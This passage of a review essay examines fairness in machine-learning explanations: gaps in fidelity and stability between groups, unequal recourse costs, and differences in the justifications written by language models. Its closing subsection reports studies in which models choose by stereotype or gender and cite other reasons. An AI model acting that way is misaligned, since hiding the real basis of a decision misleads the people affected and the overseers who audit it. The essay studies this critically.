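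This suggests that making outcomes more equal should narrow the gaps, but whether it did in one study depended on how fidelity was measured. Balagopalan and colleagues used adversarial debiasing to cut the neural network's parity gap from 14 to 9 points on the law-school records and from 2 to 0.6 on MIMIC. The decision tree's fidelity gap then fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points on the law-school records and from 2.0 to 1.6 on MIMIC. But when they measured fidelity by AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a person the model predicts as positive above one it predicts as negative, the tree's gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points on the law-school records and from 3.0 to 4.1 on MIMIC.

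Their clearest example of fair outcomes with unequal explanations is the logistic regression on MIMIC. Its parity gap between the sexes was about 1 point, but the decision tree used to explain it had an AUC gap of 8.1 points.

### Five measures of explanation quality

Many explanations are lists of attributions rather than surrogate models. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measure the fidelity of these lists in two ways in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. If the model has a weight for each input, they check how many of the explanation's top five inputs are also among the model's top five. For other models, they add a little noise to every input outside the explanation's top five and record how much the prediction changes. A large change means that the explanation left out an important input.

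They measure instability by adding noise to all the inputs and recording how far the attributions move. With $\phi(x)$ for the list of attributions and $\tilde{x}$ for the noisy copy,

$$\text{instability}(x) = E\bigl[\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

Their last two measures are consistency (whether running the method twice on the same person gives the same explanation) and sparsity (how few inputs the explanation relies on). They don't regard unequal sparsity as a fault in itself, because a model may really use more inputs for one group. Forcing the explanations to be equally short would then make them less accurate.

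Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on logistic regressions and neural networks trained on three datasets: the German credit records, COMPAS and a set of student grades. Of 162 combinations of measure, method, model and dataset, 18.5% showed a significant difference between groups. The differences were most common in sparsity and in the noise-based measure of fidelity, at 31% each. Among the methods, integrated gradients showed differences most often (33% of its tests) and MAPLE least often (4%).

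These results are suggestive, but the statistics are weak. Dai and colleagues split the data at random five times for each combination and compared the five averages for one group with the five for the other. With so few values, their test cannot give a p-value below about 0.008, but a standard correction for 162 tests requires one below 0.0003. Up to about eight of their thirty significant results could be due to chance. The five splits also reuse the same people, so a consistent difference might not appear in a new sample.

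### Comparing only the best explanations

Zhao and colleagues score an explanation by hiding the input it ranks highest and checking whether the model's prediction stops being correct. The bigger the loss of accuracy, the better the explanation. They then label the top $K$ percent of explanations as high-quality and define two gaps. The *ratio-based* gap compares how often each group receives a high-quality explanation:

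$$\Delta_{REF} = \bigl|P(\hat{q}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{q}=1 \mid s=1)\bigr|$$

Here $s$ is the group, and $\hat{q}=1$ marks a high-quality explanation. The *value-based* gap compares the average quality $EQ$ of those explanations, where $G_s^K$ is the set of people in group $s$ who received one:

$$\Delta_{VEF} = \Bigl|\frac{1}{|G_0^K|}\sum_{i \in G_0^K} EQ_i - \frac{1}{|G_1^K|}\sum_{i \in G_1^K} EQ_i\Bigr|$$

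Suppose each group has 100 people, and the top 20 explanations go to ten people from each. The ratio-based gap is zero. If the ten explanations average 0.9 in quality for one group and 0.6 for the other, the value-based gap is 0.3.

Both measures ignore differences among the other 180 people, including those with the worst explanations, presumably the people we should worry about. The quality score also depends on the model. If a decision rests on several inputs, hiding one of them may change nothing, in which case even a perfectly accurate explanation will get a low score.

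Zhao and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two existing fairness methods and with CFA, their own method for improving outcomes and explanations together. These are their results on the German credit records, in percentage points:

| Method | Parity gap | Ratio-based gap | Value-based gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 39.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Agarwal's constraint method | 24.6 | 16.1 | 23.6 |
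| Reweighting | 20.5 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| CFA | 7.2 | 10.0 | 12.9 |

All three fairness methods made outcomes more equal and explanation quality less equal, including the one designed to improve both. But the explanation gaps vary a lot across runs. The ordinary network's value-based gap has a standard deviation of 9.0, about as large as the gap itself. On the recidivism records, Agarwal's method reduced the parity gap from 6.1 to 2.0 points and the ratio-based gap from 4.5 to 0.5, so the two gaps can shrink together.

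Zhao and colleagues' evidence that fairer explanations bring fairer predictions is weaker than it appears. Their penalty for unequal explanations is the sum of two terms. The first brings the groups' internal representations closer together when the network receives all the inputs, and the second does so when the most important input is hidden. The first term is also their penalty for unequal outcomes, so outcomes would probably become more equal even if equal explanation quality had no effect on them.

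### Gaps in stability

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, measure only the stability of explanations. They average each person's SHAP and LIME attributions, then perturb the inputs by adding noise to some and replacing others with a baseline value such as the mean. The person's stability score is $1/(1+\Delta(x))$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance the attributions move. GESD (group-level explanation stability disparity) is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

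Mismatches appeared in both directions on a dataset of Portuguese students' mathematics grades. Adversarial debiasing had a parity gap of only 0.03 but the highest GESD of the four methods, at 0.07. The paper's own joint method had a GESD of 0.004 but a parity gap of 0.16.

The joint method uses a genetic algorithm to search for a learning rate, a training length and a decision cut-off that together give high accuracy, a low parity gap and a low GESD. Reweighting, which Popoola and Sheppard applied to a logistic regression, had the lowest GESD, and so the most equal stability, on all four datasets, tying with the joint method on one. Choosing a simpler model worked at least as well as optimising a neural network for equal stability. Popoola and Sheppard calculated GESD from only 100 people and gave no margins of error, so small differences between methods may mean little.

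A later measure, MESD, covers combinations of protected attributes, such as race and sex together. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, first average stability separately for people with positive and negative true results in each subgroup. Because some subgroups are tiny, they then pull each average $S$ towards the average $\bar{S}$ for everyone with the same result:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\bar{S}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

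Here $n$ is the number of people in the subgroup with that result, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\lambda$ is 10, the stability of a subgroup of ten people moves from 0.65 to 0.70, halfway to the overall average of 0.75. The stability of a subgroup of a thousand hardly changes. The final figure is a weighted average of the differences between subgroups, counting only pairs that include one of the least stable subgroups.

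On Adult, with eight subgroups by age, race and sex, Agarwal's method had the lowest parity gap (0.064) and the highest MESD (0.0043). An ordinary network had a parity gap of 0.305 and an MESD of 0.0012. Popoola and Sheppard treat results like this as evidence that fairness in outcomes and fairness in explanations diverge. The ranking supports them, but stability runs from 0 to 1, and an applicant probably wouldn't notice a difference of 0.004.

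On the recidivism records, explanation stability differed enough between subgroups to matter. With an ordinary network, it was 0.73 for one of the four subgroups by race and sex, and 0.85 to 0.88 for the others. Training for accuracy, parity and low MESD together raised it to 0.89 for that subgroup and to 0.91 or 0.92 for the others.

Low stability is not always a defect. If a model gives ten points to everyone who earns at least £30,000, an applicant just below that threshold should receive a different explanation from one just above it. A group with many members near the threshold will have less stable explanations even if every explanation is correct.

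### Agreement with the reasons people give

We can also judge an explanation by whether it matches the reasons people would give. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, do this for hate-speech detection. They use HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social-media posts in which annotators marked the words that justified their verdicts. For each post, they score how well a classifier's attributions pick out those words, on a scale from 0 to 1. They average the scores for posts about each group, such as women, refugees or Jewish people, and report the largest difference between groups.

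Using integrated gradients, they found a gap of 0.08 for BERT, a standard language model, and 0.06 for its successor RoBERTa. (The BERT figure seems too low, since their own averages for the best and worst groups, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11.) They reduced the gap to 0.03 by adding *rationale regularisation* to RoBERTa's training, which rewards it for identifying the words that annotators marked, and an adversary, which penalises it for revealing which group a post is about.

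The adversary accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. In a separate comparison, rationale regularisation alone reduced RoBERTa's gap from 0.058 to 0.052, while the adversary alone reduced it to 0.036. Rationale regularisation mainly improved overall agreement with the annotators.

Talukdar and colleagues conclude that fair predictions and fair explanations are distinct. Their main evidence is that RoBERTa classifies posts better than BERT but still has a sizeable gap between groups in its explanations. This shows that accuracy does not guarantee equal explanations, but a more accurate model does not necessarily have fairer outcomes.

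They also acknowledge that an explanation can agree with annotators without accurately reflecting how the classifier made its decision. Suppose a classifier flags a post because it mentions refugees, but the explanation highlights an insult in the same post. The annotators would probably agree with the explanation, even though the insult isn't why the classifier flagged the post.

### Whether the explanation method is at fault

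Zhao and colleagues treat a gap in explanation quality between groups as a sign that the model is biased. The main objection is that the gap may come from the explanation method or from having too little data on one group.

Balagopalan and colleagues' results support the first part of this objection. SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the inputs, even for the networks on which LIME's gaps reached 20.6 points. If the gap showed that the model was biased, it should not disappear when the explanation method changes. But SHAP's fidelity is guaranteed to be perfect with all the inputs, because its attributions add up to the model's score, and gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues shortened its explanations to a few inputs.

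The choice of method can also decide whether there seems to be a stability gap at all. For two models trained on the recidivism records, Popoola and Sheppard report these p-values for the difference in stability between groups:

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with reweighting | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Neural network from the joint method | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

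They recommend averaging the two methods because one may detect a difference the other misses. But for the logistic regression, averaging hid the difference LIME had found.

The model and the data also affect how accurate explanations are for each group. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed the data. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and used LIME to explain the models' predictions. The table gives the largest fidelity gap, in percentage points, between the groups for each problem they introduced.

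| Problem in the data | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| The inputs predict the result differently in each group (*concept shift*) | 27.6 |
| The training data leave out part of one group's range (*covariate shift*) | 4.5 |
| One group has few members in the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a relevant input | 1.6 |

The four largest gaps were all for neural networks. The size of the disadvantaged group mattered little by comparison. For networks that did not use group membership as an input, the gap was 0.19 points whether that group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Mhasawade and colleagues also trained models on equal numbers of men and women from the Adult dataset and still found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points.

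Other evidence suggests that small numbers are not the main cause. Men had the less accurate explanations on Adult, although they are the majority. Balagopalan and colleagues trained the decision tree on equal numbers from each group, but this did not reliably narrow its gaps. The two-threshold example from Dai and colleagues shows why balancing may not help. LIME fits one straight line, which cannot describe two rules however much data there is. When the groups are the same size, it draws its boundary at about 5.5, halfway between the model's real thresholds of 5 and 6, so the explanation is wrong for both groups.

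A quality gap therefore depends on both the model and the explanation method. It does not prove that the model is biased, so the objection succeeds against Zhao and colleagues' inference. The gap could still be harmful, though.

### What the cause means for the person refused

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her postcode, but LIME wrongly attributes the refusal to her income. She spends a year raising her income, applies again and is refused again. It makes no difference to her that the model was sound and the explanation method was faulty, but it matters to the bank, which can replace the explanation method without retraining the model.

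The harm is smaller, as the objection suggests, if nobody has relied on the explanation. If only the bank's engineers have seen LIME's output, they can notice the gap and switch to a better method before writing to any applicants.

When data are sparse, whether a measured gap in explanation quality reflects real harm depends on where they are sparse. If there were too few women to fit a good explanation, women receive bad explanations and the harm is real. If there are too few women in the audit, the gap may be noise, and women's explanations may be as good as men's. The correction in MESD is meant for noise from a small audit sample, but it can also hide a real gap. On the recidivism records, the smallest subgroup had an uncorrected stability of 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the others. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the low figure to the small sample in one place and treat it as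 a real disparity in another. Only more data from that group could show which interpretation is correct.

An inaccurate explanation can also change the decision when a person makes the final choice. In an example from Dai and colleagues' 2022 paper, a diagnostic model makes the same mistake for men and women by relying on details such as the name of the hospital, and only its explanations differ. The explanations for men show the mistake, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for women wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

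Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulating an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. As they widened the fidelity gap between men and women, the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions widened too. They estimate that more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools each year could receive a wrong decision for this reason. The estimate is rough because they based the simulated officer's reactions to explanations on studies of a different task.

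## What refused applicants must change: unequal recourse

The woman who scored 57 with the toy bank was three points short. *Recourse* is a refused person's ability to win approval by changing things within their control, and its cost is the effort of the easiest change that would work. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure the cost for a person with inputs $x$ as the distance to the nearest input that the model $h$ would approve:

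$$r(x) = \min_{x':\,h(x')=1} d(x,x')$$

They then average over the refused people in each group. Recourse parity holds when the averages are equal:

$$E[r(X) \mid h(X)=0, A=a] = E[r(X) \mid h(X)=0, A=b]$$

### Distance and effort

A program that searches for a counterfactual explanation solves the same problem but reports the nearest approved input instead of the distance to it. No search is needed when the score is linear. With sex held fixed, the toy bank gives one point per £1,000 of income and four per year of education, so an applicant three points short is at a distance of $3/\sqrt{1^2+4^2} \approx 0.73$ from approval. The nearest approved input has £176 more income and 0.71 more years of education.

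That answer counts a year of education as the same amount of effort as earning another £1,000. If a year of education takes as much effort as earning another £10,000, the combination that takes the least effort is about £2,600 more income and five weeks of education.

Better weights do not solve the whole problem, because changing one input can change others. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that distance-based methods leave out these side effects. Suppose a bank adds income to savings, and two applicants are each £3,000 short, so their distances to approval are the same. One saves half of any extra income, so a raise of £2,000 is enough. The other spends every extra pound on rent and needs a raise of £3,000.

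Some people cannot make the recommended change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) simulated loan applicants who could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An exhaustive search found a realistic route to approval for 96% of those refused. When each person could change only two of the four inputs, the figure fell to 54%, and with only one, to 22%. Yet the average effort these routes required rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, because the average leaves out people who have no route.

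Recourse parity could therefore hold even if many more people in one group have no way to win approval. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) also compares the share of each group for whom recourse is possible. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) tests, among other things, whether the same share of each group could win approval within a given limit on effort.

### The threshold example

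Suppose a bank approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. If the people it approves are exactly those who would repay, equalised odds holds too. But every refused person in group A is 1 unit below the threshold, while every refused person in group B is 3 units below it. If each unit of change takes everyone the same effort, recourse takes three times as much effort in group B.

Neither recourse parity nor demographic parity implies the other. Suppose the bank approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and every refused person is 1 unit below the threshold. Recourse parity then holds exactly, but demographic parity fails by 40 percentage points.

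Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object to calling the second bank's recourse fair, because three times as many people in group B need it. They multiply the average cost for refused applicants by the refusal rate, which gives the average cost across the whole group. The last row of this table shows a drawback of combining cost and refusal rate.

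| Approved, A and B | Average cost if refused, A and B | Cost × refusal rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 80%, 40% | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| 80%, 40% | 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The bank in the last row violates both demographic parity and recourse parity, but the combined figures are equal. An auditor should therefore report the two factors separately as well as combined.

Averaging only over refused people is also flawed, because the average can rise even when everyone is better off. Suppose two people are 1 and 5 units short, an average of 3. If the bank lowers its threshold by 1 unit, it approves the first person and leaves the second 4 units short. The average shortfall among refused people is now 4.

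Barrainkua and colleagues also use *social burden*, which counts only the qualified people a model refuses. It is their average recourse cost multiplied by the share of qualified people refused. If the first bank's threshold identifies repayers perfectly, its social burden is zero in both groups, so the longer distance in group B does not count as unfair under this measure.

### Fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse

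Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the main formal counterexample. Incomes in two groups are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The model approves everyone above zero, who are exactly the people who deserve approval. Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration all hold. But the average refused person is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ below the threshold, which is 0.80 in the first group and 1.60 in the second.

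The model also satisfies *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a prediction to stay the same if we change a person's group and let that change affect the person's other inputs. Here, changing the group doubles or halves an income but never moves it across zero, so the prediction stays the same. This relies on the model giving only a yes or a no. A model that gave probabilities would generally violate counterfactual fairness, because the probability would change with the income.

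They propose a stricter test for individuals: recourse should cost a person the same as it would have if that person had belonged to another group. They prove that a model passes if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect and if the same actions are available at the same cost whatever the person's group. The second condition fails if, for example, law or custom keeps one group out of certain jobs.

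In the paper's simulations with a linear true rule, meeting the first condition cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 87–90% to 65–67%. Accuracy recovered when the model also used the background factors that the protected attribute does not influence, but the simulations supplied the true values of those factors, which a real lender would have to estimate.

These models passed the individual test exactly, and the background factors had the same distribution in both groups, so the average change refused applicants needed to make should have been equally large in each group. Yet one of these models had a measured gap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary model. Each figure came from only 50 refused people per group, so chance probably explains much of the gap.

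Von Kügelgen and colleagues also estimated recourse costs on the Adult census data and found a gap of 33 between the best- and worst-placed groups. One refused person was an older woman without US nationality who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost recourse was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. For the same woman with US nationality, it was to get a professional degree, at a cost of 6.4. The 67 is 92 minus 25, so the calculation appears to treat an extra weekly hour as equal to one step up the education scale. The gap could be very different with other units.

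### Changing the model or changing the advice

Gupta and colleagues equalise recourse by changing the model. They train a support vector machine, a classifier designed to separate two classes by the widest margin, and add a penalty for the gap in average distance. Since the set of refused people depends on the model, they repeatedly retrain it and update the set. With curved boundaries, the gap across four datasets fell by 51% to 100% on the training data, but by only 23% to 55% on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%.

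They considered leaving the model unchanged and choosing advice that requires equal effort from both groups. They rejected this because people could still take an easier route that the advice left out.

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, take that approach anyway, because a company may be unable to retrain its model. They first compute ordinary counterfactuals, score how hard each is to follow, and find the group with the higher average score. For each new person, they draw a score $z$ at random from that group and penalise any counterfactual that scores below $z$. The method therefore equalises difficulty largely by making the advice harder to follow.

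These are some of their median costs before and after:

| Data and model | Before, two groups | After, two groups | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, logistic regression | 1.75, 1.20 | 2.06, 1.91 | 0.55, 0.15 |
| Crime, decision tree | 1.52, 1.06 | 1.61, 1.52 | 0.46, 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.96, 0.97 | 1.62, 1.65 | 0.01, 0.03 |

On the crime data, which describe American communities, the gap shrank, but the advice became harder to follow for both groups. On the credit data there was almost no gap to close, and following the advice took about 70% more effort for everyone. When the method searched for the closest counterfactual, the effort required rose for both groups in all nine combinations of data and model. These figures cover every correctly classified test case, including people with favourable predictions, so they do not measure the burden on refused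 people alone.

Recourse parity, as Gupta and colleagues define it, depends on the easiest change that would reverse a refusal. This method leaves that change the same and only removes it from what applicants are told.

### Recent measurements

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) test whether making outcomes fairer also makes recourse fairer. They use five datasets, three types of model and three methods of finding counterfactuals, with up to 50 refused people from each group. They measure distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and record a gap only when it goes against the disadvantaged group.

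Reweighting, which adjusts how much each training record counts, made outcomes fairer in many cases. On Taiwanese credit-card records, it raised women's true-positive rate under logistic regression from 73% of men's to 91%. But across the datasets, it increased the average distance gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, a small increase on a scale from 0 to 1. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that reweighting moves the decision boundary into regions with few similar applicants. The averaging defect could also be a cause. If the model starts approving the disadvantaged applicants closest to the boundary, those still refused may be further away on average.

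They recommend *preferential resampling*, which duplicates or removes training records near the decision boundary. On Adult, it raised the rate of favourable predictions for women under logistic regression from 32% of the men's rate to 112%. However, women's true-positive rate rose from 93% of men's to 177%, so demographic parity improved but equalised odds worsened. The reported benefits for recourse are also uncertain. The largest was in how far the recommended changes moved applicants past the cut-off, which does not measure effort, and the fairness methods showed no statistically significant differences on that measure.

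The search method had a clearer effect on the gap, which was largest when the program could recommend only the profile of a real approved applicant and close to zero when it could construct new profiles. If the gap is meant to compare the smallest changes that would get applicants approved, the search method should not affect it. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from the program recommending larger changes than necessary.

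Barrainkua and colleagues designed MISOB to reduce social burden directly. The method repeatedly retrains a model with extra weight on qualified people who face difficult recourse, and it does not require data on anyone's group. On Adult, with groups defined by race and one common search method, the burden on the worst-off group fell from 4.56 to 3.01, while accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.82. Every group's burden fell, but some fell more than others, so the gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85. An auditor who looked only at the gap would therefore prefer the original model, even though it placed a heavier burden on every group.

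They also report that equalising true-positive rates with Hardt's method made recourse harder. But when they grouped people by sex, the adjusted models had a true-positive rate of zero for both men and women, meaning they refused every qualified person. Any model that does this will make recourse hard, whatever method produced it, so the result is weak evidence of a general conflict between fair outcomes and fair recourse.

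*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measures the share of refused people who could win approval within a given budget of change, when the same change has to satisfy 24 linear models of similar accuracy. Doubling the budget narrowed the gap in this share between people under 40 and older people from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points on Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrowers' records, but widened the gap between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points on COMPAS.

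The margins of error are often wide, but opposite movements like these are not surprising. Nobody succeeds with no budget, and nearly everybody succeeds with a large enough one, so the gap is small at both extremes and larger somewhere in between. An auditor who reports the gap at only one budget could easily miss the largest gap.

### Unequal circumstances and the choice of model

A lender could object that a recourse gap only reflects unequal circumstances. If women earn less than men, refused women may need to make larger changes than refused men to be approved under any accurate model, and the lender did not cause the difference in pay.

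The income counterexample supports this objection. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that only a model that approves everyone or no one would equalise recourse in this example, which is true if both groups face the same cut-off. With separate cut-offs, the bank could equalise the average change refused applicants must make, but it would have to approve about 96% of the group with more varied incomes and 50% of the other.

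They suggest changing people's circumstances instead. A subsidy of 1.5 for everyone in the more varied group whose income is below −1.5 would reduce the gap from 0.80 to about 0.12. It would not change who gets approved, since no recipient would cross the threshold.

Most lenders use more than one input, however, and can choose how much each one counts. Suppose a record of paying bills on time separates good risks from bad ones exactly as well as income does. If the bank uses income, refused people in group A are 1 unit short and those in group B are 3 units short. If it uses payment records, every refused person is 1 unit short. The two models make the same decision about every applicant, so no outcome measure could distinguish them, but only one satisfies recourse parity. The applicants' circumstances are the same in both cases, so the bank's choice of model accounts for the difference.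 (Once applicants start acting on the advice, the bank would also need to check that better payment records still predict repayment.)

Jabbari's results show that similarly accurate models can offer very different recourse to the same person. On the German credit records, the average model left 92.5% of refused people with a route to approval within a budget of 2, but only 64.4% had such a route under all 24 models. For at least 28% of refused people, whether such a route exists therefore depends on the model. This does not show that some of the models have smaller gaps between groups.

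Gupta and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence, since they reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, although the reduction was much smaller on new data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tried the same method on simulated data, with less encouraging results. When the true rule was linear, the method cut the distance gap from 0.96 to 0.04 but also cut accuracy from 86.5% to 68.1%. When the rule was nonlinear, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but there was hardly any gap to begin with.

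There is also evidence that recourse gaps reflect more than differences in risk. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) compares men and women in the German credit records who had the same true result and similar predicted risk. The changes they needed for approval could still differ in difficulty, even though the model ignored gender. Two people can be equally far below a cut-off but differ in which of their inputs they can easily change.

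Gupta and colleagues reject the charge that equalising recourse "lowers the bar" for disadvantaged groups, because the charge assumes that the bar was in the right place. Their reply is weak when a cut-off predicts repayment perfectly, as in the income counterexample, but real cut-offs misclassify some applicants. The objection about circumstances succeeds only if no model of similar accuracy has a smaller recourse gap. To test that, an auditor would have to train alternative models on the lender's data rather than only examine the current model.

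## Justifications written by language models

Most refused applicants receive a letter and never see a Shapley value or a distance to the cut-off. A language model such as GPT-4.1 can both decide on an application and write the letter. Letters can vary in length, warmth, confidence and readability, and they can leave out whatever drove the decision.

Letters can satisfy justification parity even if they are false, as long as they are equally full, clear and respectful. For example, a hiring model that favours men could write the same courteous paragraph to every rejected applicant, giving other applicants' greater experience as the reason.

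### Explaining a decision fixed in advance

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each template contains a description of a person, a decision and a request to explain the decision. Veldanda made two versions of each, identical except for demographic cues such as the person's name, and gave both to five models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. This produced 400 pairs of explanations.

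Veldanda compared each pair on eight measures. The effect size in the last column is the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Measure | What it captures | Average difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| Elaboration | Number of distinct reasons, found by grouping similar sentences | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment | Tone, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | 0.36 | 0.68 |
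| Hedging | Uncertain words, weighted by strength, per word of text | 0.0096 | 0.81 |
| Reading level | US school grade needed to follow the text | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Variety | Different words as a share of all words | 0.045 | 0.59 |
| Specialist terms | Share of words from a professional vocabulary | 0.011 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness proxy | How much the text changes when the decision is reversed | 0.126 | 0.57 |

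For hedging, "unclear" counts 3, "might" counts 2 and "often" counts 1, so a 100-word letter with one of each scores 0.06. For the faithfulness proxy, Veldanda asked the model to justify the opposite decision about the same person and computed

$$\text{EFP} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\text{embed}(e_d),\, \text{embed}(e_{\neg d})\bigr)$$

Here $e_d$ and $e_{\neg d}$ are the two explanations, and "embed" turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

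Fixing the decision is a sensible way to isolate the wording, but it makes outcomes equal by construction. Veldanda calls decision fairness and explanation fairness "empirically separable", but this experiment cannot establish that because none of the five models made a decision. A model that explains unequally here might also decide unequally if it had the choice, and it might explain its own decisions differently.

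### What the p-values measure

Veldanda reports that all eight measures differ between groups, with every p-value below 10⁻⁶² on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones, but Veldanda applied it to absolute differences, which cannot be negative. After the test drops the exact zeros, its p-value depends almost entirely on how many pairs differ. With 400 such pairs it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷, whether the letters differ by one word or by a thousand. Four of Veldanda's eight p-values, after correction for multiple testing, are 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, within a factor of two of that value.

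The effect sizes have the same problem. Suppose the applicant's identity has no effect on a model's letters, and their lengths vary randomly from prompt to prompt, so that the differences in length follow a bell curve around zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the absolute differences have an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. Random variation alone would then give an effect size of 1.32, which counts as large and is higher than any in the table.

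The study needs a baseline for how much a letter changes when one name replaces another from the same group, but Veldanda reports no such swaps. Veldanda ran each prompt once at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word. This removes most of the randomness between repeated runs, but trivial changes in the prompt, such as replacing Emily with Claire, can still alter the output. If that replacement alters a letter by 30 words on average, then a 30-word difference between Emily and Ahmed is not evidence of an effect of religion.

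In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same résumé. The top-five lists overlapped by only 0.527, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they sent identical prompts twice, the lists overlapped by about the same amount, 0.517. Without that baseline, the low overlap between the male and female versions could easily be mistaken for evidence of bias. The baseline covered only eight résumés, at a temperature that allows some randomness.

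### Which group gets the fuller letter

Signed differences are more informative, because random changes in wording tend to cancel out. Veldanda reports 25 of them, covering five of the eight measures and five kinds of comparison, and marks four as significant. Women received 17.3 more words and 1.25 more distinct reasons than men. Muslim applicants received 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, and their text was about half a school grade harder to read. The differences by race, by age, and between people who differed in more than one attribute were not significant.

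Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 tests, so four are only weak evidence of a real pattern. The p-value for Muslim applicants' missing reasons is 0.032, and a standard correction for 25 tests would require 0.002. The 40 religion pairs are not independent observations, because they come from eight templates, each given to five models. Women's explanations were longer in 60% of 105 pairs, which gives a p-value very close to 0.05 in a sign test.

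Veldanda's data do not show the pattern in the paper's imagined opening case, where a white man gets a thoughtful rejection and an equally qualified Black woman gets a single dismissive sentence. Racial minorities received 2.2 fewer words than white applicants on average, and people who belonged to a minority in more than one respect received 3.5 more words than their counterparts. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

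The models differed more than the groups did. The average gap in length within a pair was 74.0 words for Qwen3 and 12.6 for Llama. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Anyone who received the short version would have grounds to complain, whatever caused it. Veldanda capped each response at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed Qwen3's preliminary reasoning before measuring the rest. If the reasoning counted towards the cap, the cap may have cut off some of the shortest explanations.

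### Telling the model to explain fairly

Veldanda tried two corrective instructions on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the models with the largest differences. One was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Of 32 comparisons with the original prompts, six showed a significant improvement. For GPT-OSS, both instructions slightly narrowed the gap in the number of reasons, from 4.2 to about 3.2. The other four improvements were in the faithfulness proxy, where the gap between groups fell by 78% to 95%.

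That fall may or may not be an improvement. The proxy is high when a model writes very different texts for an approval and a refusal. The gap would shrink if the instructions made explanations track the decision equally well for both groups, but also if the model started giving everyone an explanation that fits any decision, such as "we considered all relevant factors". Veldanda acknowledges that the proxy cannot distinguish these cases and that people would have to read the explanations to find out.

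Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging, reading level, variety or specialist terms. Qwen3's average gap in length rose from 74 to 101 words under the instruction to ignore personal characteristics, but the increase was not significant. Veldanda takes the lack of improvement as consistent with inequalities that training has built into the models and that a prompt cannot remove. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the measured differences are ordinary variation in wording, which an instruction to treat groups equally would not correct.

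### Reasons that leave out the real influence

A model can also decide unequally and give a justification that doesn't reveal it, as Turpin and colleagues documented in 2023. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin's team took ambiguous questions designed to reveal stereotypes and added weak evidence about each person, such as what the person was doing. The models could then choose the stereotyped answer and justify it with the weak evidence.

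Matton and colleagues give a simple example of the same behaviour. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

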